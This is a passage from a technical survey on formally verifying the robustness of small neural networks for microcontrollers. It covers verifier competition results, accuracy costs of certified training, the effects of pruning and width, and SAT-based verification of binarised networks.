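|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 229,888 | 2/255 | 6.58% |
| CNN7 with twice as many filters | 459,264 | 2/255 | 14.33% |
| CNN7 | 229,888 | 8/255 | 1.34% |
| CNN7 with twice as many filters | 459,264 | 8/255 | 1.32% |

For a fixed network, a larger radius means more unstable neurons. Here the timeouts fell, because training for a larger radius forces the network to have tighter bounds. Doubling the number of filters more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and made no difference at 8/255. (The first network in the table certifies 66.04% of the test images, slightly more than the 65.08% of AD-CERT.)

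### What verifiers have managed so far

Li and colleagues, whose survey covers tools up to 2022, put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for networks without special training, and at about 100,000 neurons, with a few minutes per image, for networks trained to be certifiable. Judging by the 2026 timeouts, the limit for certifiable networks seems to have at least doubled, since the verifier settled more than 93% of cases on CNN7, which has about 230,000 neurons. The failures on adversarially trained networks give no sign of similar progress for networks without such training.

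In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to check one property on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, and left four networks undecided. The competition now uses 186 cases, including that property for all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. In 2026, three tools settled every case. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, as all three ran on a graphics card. SuperSimple settled 92 of the cases, about half, without splitting.

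The whole competition had 3,373 cases in its main track. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on a selection of benchmarks show how loosely difficulty follows the number of parameters:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
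| Aircraft component wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Malware detectors | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Image classifiers, seven hidden layers of 250 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

These shares can't be compared with certified accuracy, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the cases. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that plain CROWN could already verify. The VGG16 cases change anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and were probably easy because the changes were small enough to leave few neurons unstable.

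The networks for component wear, which estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from a series of measurements, are the closest to an embedded sensor model. Seven tools settled every case. In the robustness cases, however, only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs could change, by between 5% and 40%. If all of them could change, many more neurons would be unstable.

The sentence filters have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and even they often need splitting. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 robust cases. Only two of the verifiers that split proved all 418 within the limit of 20 seconds per case. Another benchmark translates 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer of at most 700 ReLUs. Such translations are used to prove that verification is NP-complete, yet four tools settled all 100 cases, so exponential growth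 need not prevent exact verification if the network is small enough.

Verifiers can make mistakes even on small networks. On the sentence filters, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and nnenum 54, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN received one penalty in the whole main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, received none and came second with 3,108 cases settled. When each proof takes seconds, checking it with a second tool adds little time.

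### The bill for a whole test set

Measuring certified accuracy requires a verdict on every test image, and the undecided images take most of the time. The 658 timeouts of CNN7 at 2/255 took 183 hours, and the 1,433 timeouts of the wider version took 398 hours.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained CNN7 with a wide range of settings and kept the Pareto front for each training method, which is the set of networks where no other setting improved natural or certified accuracy without lowering the other. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, exact verification took a total of 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR, with each run using one high-end graphics card. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the same networks on both fronts. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the fronts unchanged.

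A developer can therefore compare candidate networks with a short time limit and keep the long one for the network that will run on the device. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to verify a few more images.

### What fits on a microcontroller

*Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) reports that microcontrollers often have only a few hundred kilobytes of on-chip memory and run at 40 to 400 MHz. The models they run commonly take up less than 1 MB, often 64 to 256 KB. CNN7 would need about 17 MB at one byte per weight. Verification before deployment runs on the developer's computer, so the chip's speed does not limit it.

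A device's memory directly limits the number of weights in a network, but only loosely limits the number of ReLUs. The device needs to hold the outputs of only a few layers at a time, and it can reuse that space for later layers. A device with little memory can therefore run a network with many ReLUs, as long as no single layer is too large.

The standard examples of embedded models come from a benchmark that Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021) describe in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*. It has four reference networks:

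| Task | Input | Network | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken keywords | 49 × 10 sound features | small convolutional network | 52.5 KB |
| Classifying images | 32 × 32 colour image | residual network | 96 KB |
| Detecting faulty machines by sound | 640 sound features | autoencoder | 270 KB |
| Detecting a person | 96 × 96 image | MobileNetV1 | 325 KB |

### Counting the ReLUs

The autoencoder is the easiest to count because all its layers are fully connected. It compresses 640 numbers to 8 and then estimates the original 640 from those 8. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar sound, and therefore a possible fault.

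| Layers | Weights | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Four encoder layers of 128 | 131,072 | 512 |
| Bottleneck of 8 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Four decoder layers of 128 | 50,176 | 512 |
| Output of 640 | 81,920 | 0 |
| Total | 264,192 | 1,032 |

The autoencoder's total is a tenth of the 10,000 neurons that Li and colleagues considered feasible to verify without special training. But it has nine hidden layers, more than their six, and its narrow bottleneck tends to loosen interval bounds further. The closest measured case is a group of image classifiers with seven hidden layers of 250, or 1,750 ReLUs. The group mixes ordinary training with two methods meant to make verification easier. With 30 seconds per case, alpha-beta-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs and left 28 cases open, so it proved fewer than half of the cases with no known counterexample. The autoencoder is small enough that exact verification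 is worth trying, especially at a small radius, but without certified training it may not give an answer.

It also needs a different robustness condition, because its output is a reconstruction rather than a set of class scores. An attacker trying to hide a fault would lower the squared reconstruction error. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, that error is a convex quadratic function of the input, and standard solvers can find its minimum efficiently. An attacker trying to cause a false alarm would raise the error, and finding the maximum of such a function over a box is NP-hard in general, even without any ReLUs. A verifier would probably have to compute bounds on that maximum instead.

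The image classifier has a much smaller file and far more ReLUs. *Benchmarking TinyML Systems* (2020) describes it as an eight-layer residual network, and Banbury and colleagues give it three stacks of convolutions. Suppose the stacks have 16, 32 and 64 filters, which gives about 77,000 weights and is consistent with the 96 KB file:

| Part | Positions | Filters | ReLU layers | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
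| First convolution | 32 × 32 | 16 | 1 | 16,384 |
| First stack | 32 × 32 | 16 | 2 | 32,768 |
| Second stack | 16 × 16 | 32 | 2 | 16,384 |
| Third stack | 8 × 8 | 64 | 2 | 8,192 |
| Total | | | 7 | 73,728 |

That is nearly one ReLU per weight, whereas the autoencoder has one per 256 weights. Exact verification of this classifier is probably infeasible after ordinary or adversarial training, because it has seven times as many neurons as the limit for networks trained that way. It should be feasible after certified training, since the classifier has about a third as many ReLUs as CNN7. The benchmark measures accuracy on 200 test images, so with a limit of 100 seconds per image, the run would take under six hours. However, a sample of 200 gives certified accuracy only to within about seven percentage points.

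The keyword recogniser has only 38,600 parameters, but it is also convolutional, so its file size is a poor guide to its ReLU count. The person detector is the hardest of the four to verify. The standard MobileNetV1 layout, at the benchmark's quarter width, has about 230,000 ReLUs in 27 convolutional layers, which is as many ReLUs as CNN7 has, but in a network about four times as deep. The competition's CIFAR-100 residual networks, which have 19 to 21 layers and were trained with CROWN bounds, come closest to it in depth, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 80% of their cases. An exact proof for the person detector may therefore be possible after certified training, but it would be a research project, even though the model fits in 325 KB.

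## What does a certified radius cost in accuracy?

Certified training keeps the bounds tight by restricting the weights, and the restricted network makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. This loss of natural accuracy depends mostly on the task. It is less than one percentage point for handwritten digits. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it is about 12 points at a radius of 2/255 and about 37 at 8/255. Most of these measurements come from a network with 17 million weights, so they may not hold for embedded models.

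### One network, five tests

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with the published figures for older ones, which came from different verifiers and less careful tuning. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues instead trained the same seven-layer network, CNN7, with six certified methods and searched for good settings for each. This shrank the lead of the newer methods. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points in the published figures to 0.15 points.

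The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and the certified method that reached the highest certified accuracy (TAPS on MNIST, MTL-IBP elsewhere):

| Test | Ordinary: natural | PGD: natural | PGD: under attack | Certified training: natural | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
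| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 35.93% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

The PGD networks have no column for certified accuracy because it was about zero in every row.

The size of the radius is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. A radius of 0.1 on MNIST, about 25 grey levels, lowers natural accuracy by a third of a percentage point, while a radius of eight grey levels on CIFAR-10 lowers it by 37 points. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they probably stay distinct under changes that would make a cat hard to tell from a dog.

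For a given network, certified accuracy falls increasingly fast as the radius grows. Gowal and colleagues trained one MNIST network at a radius of 0.4. Its natural accuracy was 98.34%, and its certified accuracy was 95.52% at a radius of 0.2, 91.95% at 0.3 and 85.12% at 0.4.

Natural accuracy and certified accuracy measure two separate losses. Out of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the MTL-IBP network at radius 2/255 classifies about 79 correctly. Verification proves 64 of these robust, attacks succeed on 11 more, and the remaining three or so are undecided. At 8/255, the network classifies 54 correctly, and verification proves 35 robust.

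### Paying for robustness and paying for proof

On CIFAR-10, most of the natural accuracy lost in certified training comes from making robustness provable rather than from robustness itself. At 2/255, adversarial training (the PGD columns) lowers natural accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and certified training lowers it by a further 9.9. At 8/255, the two drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points.

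The provable MTL-IBP network is no more robust to attack than the PGD network. At 2/255, its accuracy under attack is 67.69%, nearly five points lower. At 8/255, both score about 36%, and EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48%. The designer gives up natural accuracy, and sometimes robustness, to be able to prove which answers no perturbation within the radius can change.

A better attack could still lower the figures for adversarial training, but not the certified 64.41%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the certified accuracy is already slightly higher than the PGD network's accuracy under attack, so the certified network loses less than a point of natural accuracy and no robustness relative to PGD.

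Mao and colleagues also compared their networks with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and does worse for changes of this kind. The best smoothed CIFAR-10 networks had 51.98% certified accuracy and 65.47% natural accuracy at 2/255, and 14.57% certified accuracy and 39.86% natural accuracy at 8/255.

### Failures fall on the same images

If certified methods failed on different images, the failures would look like bad luck in training. They mostly fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks could certify each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

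| Radius | Certified by all six | Expected if independent | Certified by none | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4,311 | 507 | 2,350 | 35 |
| 8/255 | 2,268 | 18 | 5,206 | 766 |

At a radius of 8/255, more than half the images have no certificate from any method. A designer should check which inputs these are, because the average doesn't show whether one class of objects has almost no certified images.

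### Natural accuracy and the verifier

The newer methods recover some natural accuracy, but only for a developer who can run an exact verifier. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified with exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
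| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Training with MTL-IBP instead of IBP raises natural accuracy by 11 points, but interval bounds, the fastest check, can then prove almost nothing. This matters a great deal if each proof has to take milliseconds, because only the IBP-trained network keeps nearly all its certificates under that check. Developers who can run all the proofs on their own computers before deployment lose little by using MTL-IBP.

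### The whole curve

Every certified training method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of accuracy figures can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best pairs along the whole trade-off curve. For each method and test, they ran three searches of 100 training runs each, choosing the settings for most runs with a statistical model of the earlier results. They ranked the networks with fast, incomplete verifiers and used an exact verifier only on the best.

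These are some of the CIFAR-10 networks they found:

| Radius | Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 51.87% | 35.74% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82% | 32.55% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% | 28.33% |

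At a radius of 2/255, giving up half a point of certified accuracy raises natural accuracy by almost three points. Gaining another 1.1 points of natural accuracy lowers certified accuracy by a further 4.1 points. A developer who picks the network with the highest certified accuracy may therefore lose much more natural accuracy than they gain in certified accuracy.

Better settings also helped the older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 67.60% in *CTBENCH* to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%. Much of the improvement seems to come from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss during training, which later versions of the method had dropped. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 35.97% to 39.75%, and its certified accuracy rose from 27.73% to 30.67%.

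So poor tuning caused part of the apparent loss in accuracy from certified training. But even the best of these networks at 2/255 has a natural accuracy eight points below that of an ordinarily trained network, and about a quarter of its correct answers have no proof of robustness.

### Little progress at large radii

At a radius of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that each of the four methods they compared produced at least one of the best pairs of natural and certified accuracy. Plain IBP, the oldest of the four, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, about the same as MTL-IBP, and 50.98% natural accuracy, three points lower than MTL-IBP. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

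Published results support them. The best certified accuracy for this test was 32.04% in 2018, 34.97% in 2021 and 35.84% in 2026. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with six methods, three times each with different random seeds, five of the methods averaged between 34.89% and 35.32%, and the spread between runs was about as large as the differences between methods. Results for MNIST at a radius of 0.3 look similar. Kaulen and colleagues think certified training has probably reached a performance barrier there, although at a much more useful level of accuracy.

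A likely reason is that large boxes need tight bounds, and the newer methods get their advantage by relaxing that requirement. In *CTBENCH*, the best networks at small radii had the loosest interval bounds. At large radii this relation no longer held, and loosening the bounds could reduce certified accuracy.

A certified radius of 8/255 is therefore a poor target for now for an embedded model that classifies photographs. The model would misclassify nearly half of unperturbed images, and new training methods have brought less than one point of improvement in five years.

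### Why published figures are too high

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test images, then report accuracy on those same images, so the chosen settings suit that test set partly by chance. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. They also measured the effect by setting aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing the settings on those, and only then using the test set.

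The resulting curve was worse for every method at 2/255, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Training on fewer images usually makes a network worse, which could explain some of the drop, but the earlier evaluations were clearly biased upward.

Random seeds add a smaller distortion. A search that trains each candidate once favours lucky runs. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected settings with three seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point, so they ignore smaller differences. In *CTBENCH*, the MTL-IBP network with 64.41% certified accuracy came from a setting that averaged 64.00% over three seeds. By the half-point threshold, AD-CERT's 0.48-point lead over CC-Dist's published result could be noise.

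A developer who follows a published recipe should expect somewhat lower figures on new data and should keep a separate set of inputs for choosing the settings.

### How small were the tested networks?

Most research on certified training uses networks far larger than the 1 MB or less of a typical microcontroller model. For CIFAR-10, the sizes are:

| Network | Weights | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN7 (twice the filters) | 35.2 million | 459,264 |
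| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 229,888 |
| Narrow CNN7 (half the filters) | 8.5 million | 115,200 |
| CNN5 (five layers) | 4.3 million | 90,624 |
| Gowal's medium network | 1.2 million | 47,000 |
| Network from a pruning study | 0.67 million | 75,876 |
| Gowal's small network | 0.47 million | 8,300 |
| MLPerf Tiny image classifier | 0.08 million | about 74,000 |

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, the largest of which has the same layout as CNN7. IBP often worked better with larger networks, but with adversarial training on MNIST, the large network did worse than the medium one, probably because it overfitted.

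Their small network would fit on many microcontrollers, but it is still six times the size of the MLPerf Tiny classifier.

### Width and depth

In their earlier study of interval bounds, Mao and colleagues varied the number of filters in CNN7 and measured certified accuracy on test images:

| Test | Training | Half width | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 18.76% | 19.46% | 19.92% |
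| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.54% | 21.21% | 21.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | not tested | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | not tested | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | not tested | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | not tested | 34.12% | 34.95% |

On MNIST, quadrupling the width added between 0.09 and 0.47 points. Extra width helps slightly in almost every case, though IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Mao and colleagues point out that these gains are comparable to those from several years of new training methods.

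Halving the network's width on Tiny ImageNet lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points and natural accuracy by about one point, which is encouraging for designers who want a smaller network. But the MLPerf Tiny classifier has less than a hundredth of CNN7's weights, and the table doesn't show whether the loss stays small at that size.

Mao and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP) to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images rose up to seven layers and then fell. Extra capacity should only help on training images, so the fall suggests that IBP restricted the deeper networks more strongly. The researchers recommend moderate depth and large width.

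Designers of embedded models often use deep, narrow networks. The MLPerf Tiny person detector, for example, has 27 narrow convolutional layers. A designer who wants certificates may do better with a shallower, wider network of the same file size, if the device has enough working memory for the larger layers.

### Five layers against seven

Two comparisons suggest that CNN5, with a quarter of CNN7's weights, loses little. Mao and colleagues trained both on MNIST at 0.3 and counted the images without a certificate:

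| Training | CNN5 | CNN7 | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 771 | 620 | 526 | 48 |
| SABR | 793 | 632 | 541 | 50 |
| MTL-IBP | 746 | 610 | 516 | 46 |

CNN5's certified accuracy is about 1.5 points lower. It fails on most of the images that defeat CNN7, and on roughly 240 others.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for CNN5, the narrow and wide versions of CNN7, and a nine-layer network. The wide CNN7 performed very well along the whole curve. But for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, one CNN5 network also produced one of the best pairs, so no larger network beat it on both measures. For SABR, the standard CNN7 produced more than half of the best pairs.

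This experiment somewhat favours small networks, because the verifier had only 300 seconds per image, compared with 1,000 in the main experiments, and a wide network is more likely to run out of time. Kaulen and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that a longer limit might widen the wide networks' lead. But a developer with limited computing time faces the same limit, and CNN5 also needed less search time than the wide CNN7 with MTL-IBP, at 114 hours compared with 409.

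### Does pruning help?

Pruning is a common way to shrink embedded models by removing weights, usually those closest to zero. It could also make the models easier to certify. The radius of a layer's output box is $|W|\,r$, so setting a weight to zero can only narrow that box. However, it may also reduce accuracy if the weight was useful.

*Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) tests this on a network with 670,000 weights, which would fit in under 1 MB. The researchers trained it with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion, removed the smallest 20% of the convolution weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. They repeated this 16 times, until about 3% of the convolution weights remained.

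Their best version adds a penalty for unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh\!\Big(1 + \frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the scale that batch normalisation gives to the neuron's channel. If the neuron is stable, $l$ and $u$ have the same sign and the penalty is low. If the interval extends far on both sides of zero, $lu$ is a large negative number and the penalty approaches 1. Dividing by $\gamma^2$ spares channels with a large scale, which tend to matter more to the output.

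Pruning with this penalty improved both kinds of accuracy on all four tests. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes:

| Test | Unpruned: natural | Unpruned: certified | Pruned: natural | Pruned: certified | Convolution weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.1% | 43.0% | 62.2% | 51.2% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 31.5% | 51% |
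| SVHN, 2/255 | 76.3% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 68.3% | 8% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 77.2% | 68.8% | 80.5% | 74.0% | 5% |

An eight-point gain from removing weights is compatible with the finding that wider networks do better, because this kind of pruning removes connections but leaves most of the neurons in place. Removing whole channels, which narrows the network, helped less, giving at most 59.2% natural and 47.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

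But the evidence is weak, because each certified accuracy comes from verifying only the first 200 images of a test set and so has a margin of error of about seven points. The comparison also favors the pruned networks, since the one reported from each series was the best on those same images, while the unpruned network was not selected this way.

The unpruned network may also have been badly trained. Mao and colleagues trained an unpruned four-layer network with plain IBP and reached 63.0% natural and 51.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That matches the pruned network in the table, so much of the gain may come from a poor starting point. The study's best pruned network, trained with a different certified method, did slightly better, with 64.0% natural and 54.0% certified accuracy.

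Removing individual weights saves memory only if the device stores the remaining ones in compressed form with their positions, because they are scattered through each layer. Removing whole channels gives an ordinary smaller network that any device can run. It also speeds up verification, roughly halving the time for each 30% of channels removed.

Pruning does not replace certified training. An adversarially trained version of the same network had 82.4% natural accuracy and 1.5% certified accuracy. Pruning it to 3% of its convolution weights raised certified accuracy to 23.5% but lowered natural accuracy to 62.2%. The pruned network from certified training had the same natural accuracy and more than twice the certified accuracy.

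### Do small networks pay more?

The pruning study includes both adversarial and certified training on one small network, so that network's accuracy loss can be roughly compared with that of CNN7 in *CTBENCH*. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, switching from adversarial training to CROWN-IBP lowered the small network's natural accuracy from 82.4% to 54.1%, a loss of 28 points. The same switch lowered CNN7's natural accuracy from 88.67% to 67.60%, a loss of 21 points.

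That difference is in the expected direction, but tuning matters more than size here. With the better CROWN-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues found, CNN7's accuracy loss falls to about 12 points. Nobody knows how much the same tuning effort would reduce the small network's 28-point loss.

The evidence suggests that shrinking CNN7 by a factor of two to four reduces accuracy only slightly. The effect of shrinking it by a factor of a hundred or more is unknown. A straightforward experiment could measure it by training a network of about 100,000 weights with MTL-IBP or SABR, choosing the settings on separate validation images, and running an exact verifier on the whole test set. None of these studies includes this experiment.

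### Other inputs

A device with an outdoor camera needs more than accuracy on clean test images, because it must also handle fog, blur and changing light. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that were not used in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training made networks more resilient to local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast, which alter every pixel by more than the radius allows.

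Each network's score was the share of its clean accuracy that it kept, so a higher score does not always mean more correct answers. A network that starts at 54% and keeps nine tenths of that gets 49% right, while one that starts at 91% and keeps only six tenths gets 55% right.

All the accuracy figures above come from images, but many embedded models process sound, movement, heart signals or network traffic. Certified networks for those tasks could lose much more accuracy or much less, since the loss already differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2026 verification competition included malware detectors and component-wear networks, but its results cover only selected cases and so don't give certified accuracy for a whole test set.

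The radius does not carry over either, because two grey levels have no equivalent in an accelerometer reading. The designer has to decide how far an attacker could plausibly shift each measurement. A single $\epsilon$ for every input makes sense only if the inputs are scaled to comparable units.

The MLPerf Tiny keyword recogniser receives 490 features that the device computes from a recording, but an attacker with a loudspeaker changes the recording. A certificate for a ball around the features protects against that attacker only if the designer also shows that every permitted change to the recording keeps the features inside the ball.

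## Can a network be built so that exact proofs are cheap?

Certified training tightens the bounds, which also makes exact proofs faster. A developer can also speed up proofs directly by penalising unstable neurons during training, reducing weights and activations to single bits, or building the classifier out of logic gates. These designs all suit small devices and can cut the time for an exact proof from minutes or hours to seconds or milliseconds. However, one-bit networks, which have the fastest proofs on images, lose a lot of accuracy.

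### Keeping neurons stable

The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues needs a binary variable, the on-off switch, for every unstable ReLU and none for a stable one. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore trained networks to have few unstable ReLUs. They started from adversarial training and added this penalty for each neuron whose input lies between $l$ and $u$:

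$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u)$$

This penalty changes smoothly, so it gives training a gradient, which a count of unstable neurons would not. For an interval from −0.5 to 1 the penalty is −0.46, and raising the lower end to −0.1 reduces it to −0.72. The pruning study used a rescaled version of the same penalty.

Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, but merge the weights of always-on neurons into the next layer so that terms can cancel. For example, if an input $z$ lies between 0 and 1, the neurons $z + 2$ and $2 - z$ are always on and their sum is exactly 4, but ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5. In the third layer of one MNIST network, an average of 70 neurons counted as unstable under ordinary interval bounds, 43 under the refined bounds, and 32 under the verifier's own, tighter bounds.

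They also made the network simpler in other ways, and measured each step on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at a radius of 0.1:

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 19.00% |
| Adding a penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 22 s | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 503 | 11.7 s | 98.99% | 89.13% |
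| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 6.4 s | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| Adding the stability penalty | 101 | 0.49 s | 98.68% | 94.33% |

The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of an hour each, and the others cover all 10,000 with a limit of two minutes each. Accuracy under PGD was about 95% in every row, so the network did not become noticeably more robust. Instead, the verifier could prove more of the robustness that was already there. Removing the smallest weights hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs but halved the solving time, because it left fewer variables in the linear programs.

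On CIFAR-10 the stability penalty reduced natural accuracy more. At 8/255, natural accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, but the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 666 to 54 and certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27% because far more proofs finished in time. At 2/255, natural accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%, and certified accuracy rose only from 45.53% to 45.93%.

These networks are small enough for many microcontrollers. The CIFAR-10 version has about 215,000 weights, one-eightieth as many as CNN7. It certifies far fewer images at 2/255 than CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, partly because it is smaller and partly because its training method is older. IBP training also makes neurons stable, and it gave higher certified accuracy at 8/255 in the same year, though on a larger network. The stability penalty now looks more useful as an addition to certified training than as a replacement for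 it.

### One neuron as a count

A binarised network restricts each weight to −1 or 1 and each hidden neuron's output to a single bit. The device can then multiply with a bitwise operation and add by counting ones. Most verifiers for ReLU networks can't handle a neuron whose output jumps from 0 to 1, but such a neuron translates exactly into Boolean logic.

Take a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and weights 1, 1 and −1. Suppose that batch normalisation multiplies the sum by 0.8 and subtracts 0.5. The neuron outputs 1 when

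$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) - 0.5 \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1 + x_2 - x_3 \ge 0.625$$

Let $\neg x_3$ stand for "not $x_3$", which equals $1 - x_3$. Adding 1 to both sides gives

$$x_1 + x_2 + \neg x_3 \ge 1.625$$

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 doesn't change the output. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_3$ hold. A rule about how many conditions on a list must hold is called a cardinality constraint. At the input (1, 1, 0) all three conditions hold, so an attacker can change the output by flipping two bits but not by flipping one.

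A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses, as in 3SAT, but each clause can have any number of conditions, at least one of which must hold. To check robustness, a developer uses the solver to search for a permitted input that the network assigns to a different class. Showing that no such input exists proves that the network is robust over the permitted inputs.

The three-input neuron takes six clauses. A neuron that needs at least 50 of 100 conditions would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ if someone wrote them out directly. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a running count. They add a variable $r_{i,j}$ that is true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ conditions $c_1, \dots, c_i$ hold, and link these variables with the rule

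$$r_{i,j} \;\Leftrightarrow\; r_{i-1,j} \ \text{ or } \ (c_i \text{ and } r_{i-1,j-1})$$

This takes about 5,000 extra variables for the large neuron. The formulas for a whole network with 500 hidden neurons still averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. Given five minutes per image, a SAT solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST images at a radius of one grey level, and an integer-programming solver settled 130. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) reports similar speeds. Queries on a network with three layers of 100 neurons took one to eleven minutes, even with an optimised encoding.

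### A solver that keeps count

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, sped up these proofs with a system called EEV. Its solver stores each cardinality constraint whole and counts how many of its conditions are already true or false. In the example, once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the solver sets the output to 1 whatever $x_3$ is. If the output is 0 and $x_1$ is 1, it sets $x_2$ to 0 and $x_3$ to 1. Like other modern SAT solvers, it tries a value, works out the consequences and derives a new clause from each contradiction. It was faster than three existing solvers in every comparison, by a factor of 40 on average.

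How the network is trained matters at least as much as the solver. Zero weights shorten the constraints, and the usual way to get them is to set every weight near zero to zero. This leaves the convolutions dense, which lengthens many constraints because the same weights are reused at every position in the image. In a small MNIST network, only 16% and 40% of the weights in the two convolutions were zero, compared with 84% in the large fully connected layer.

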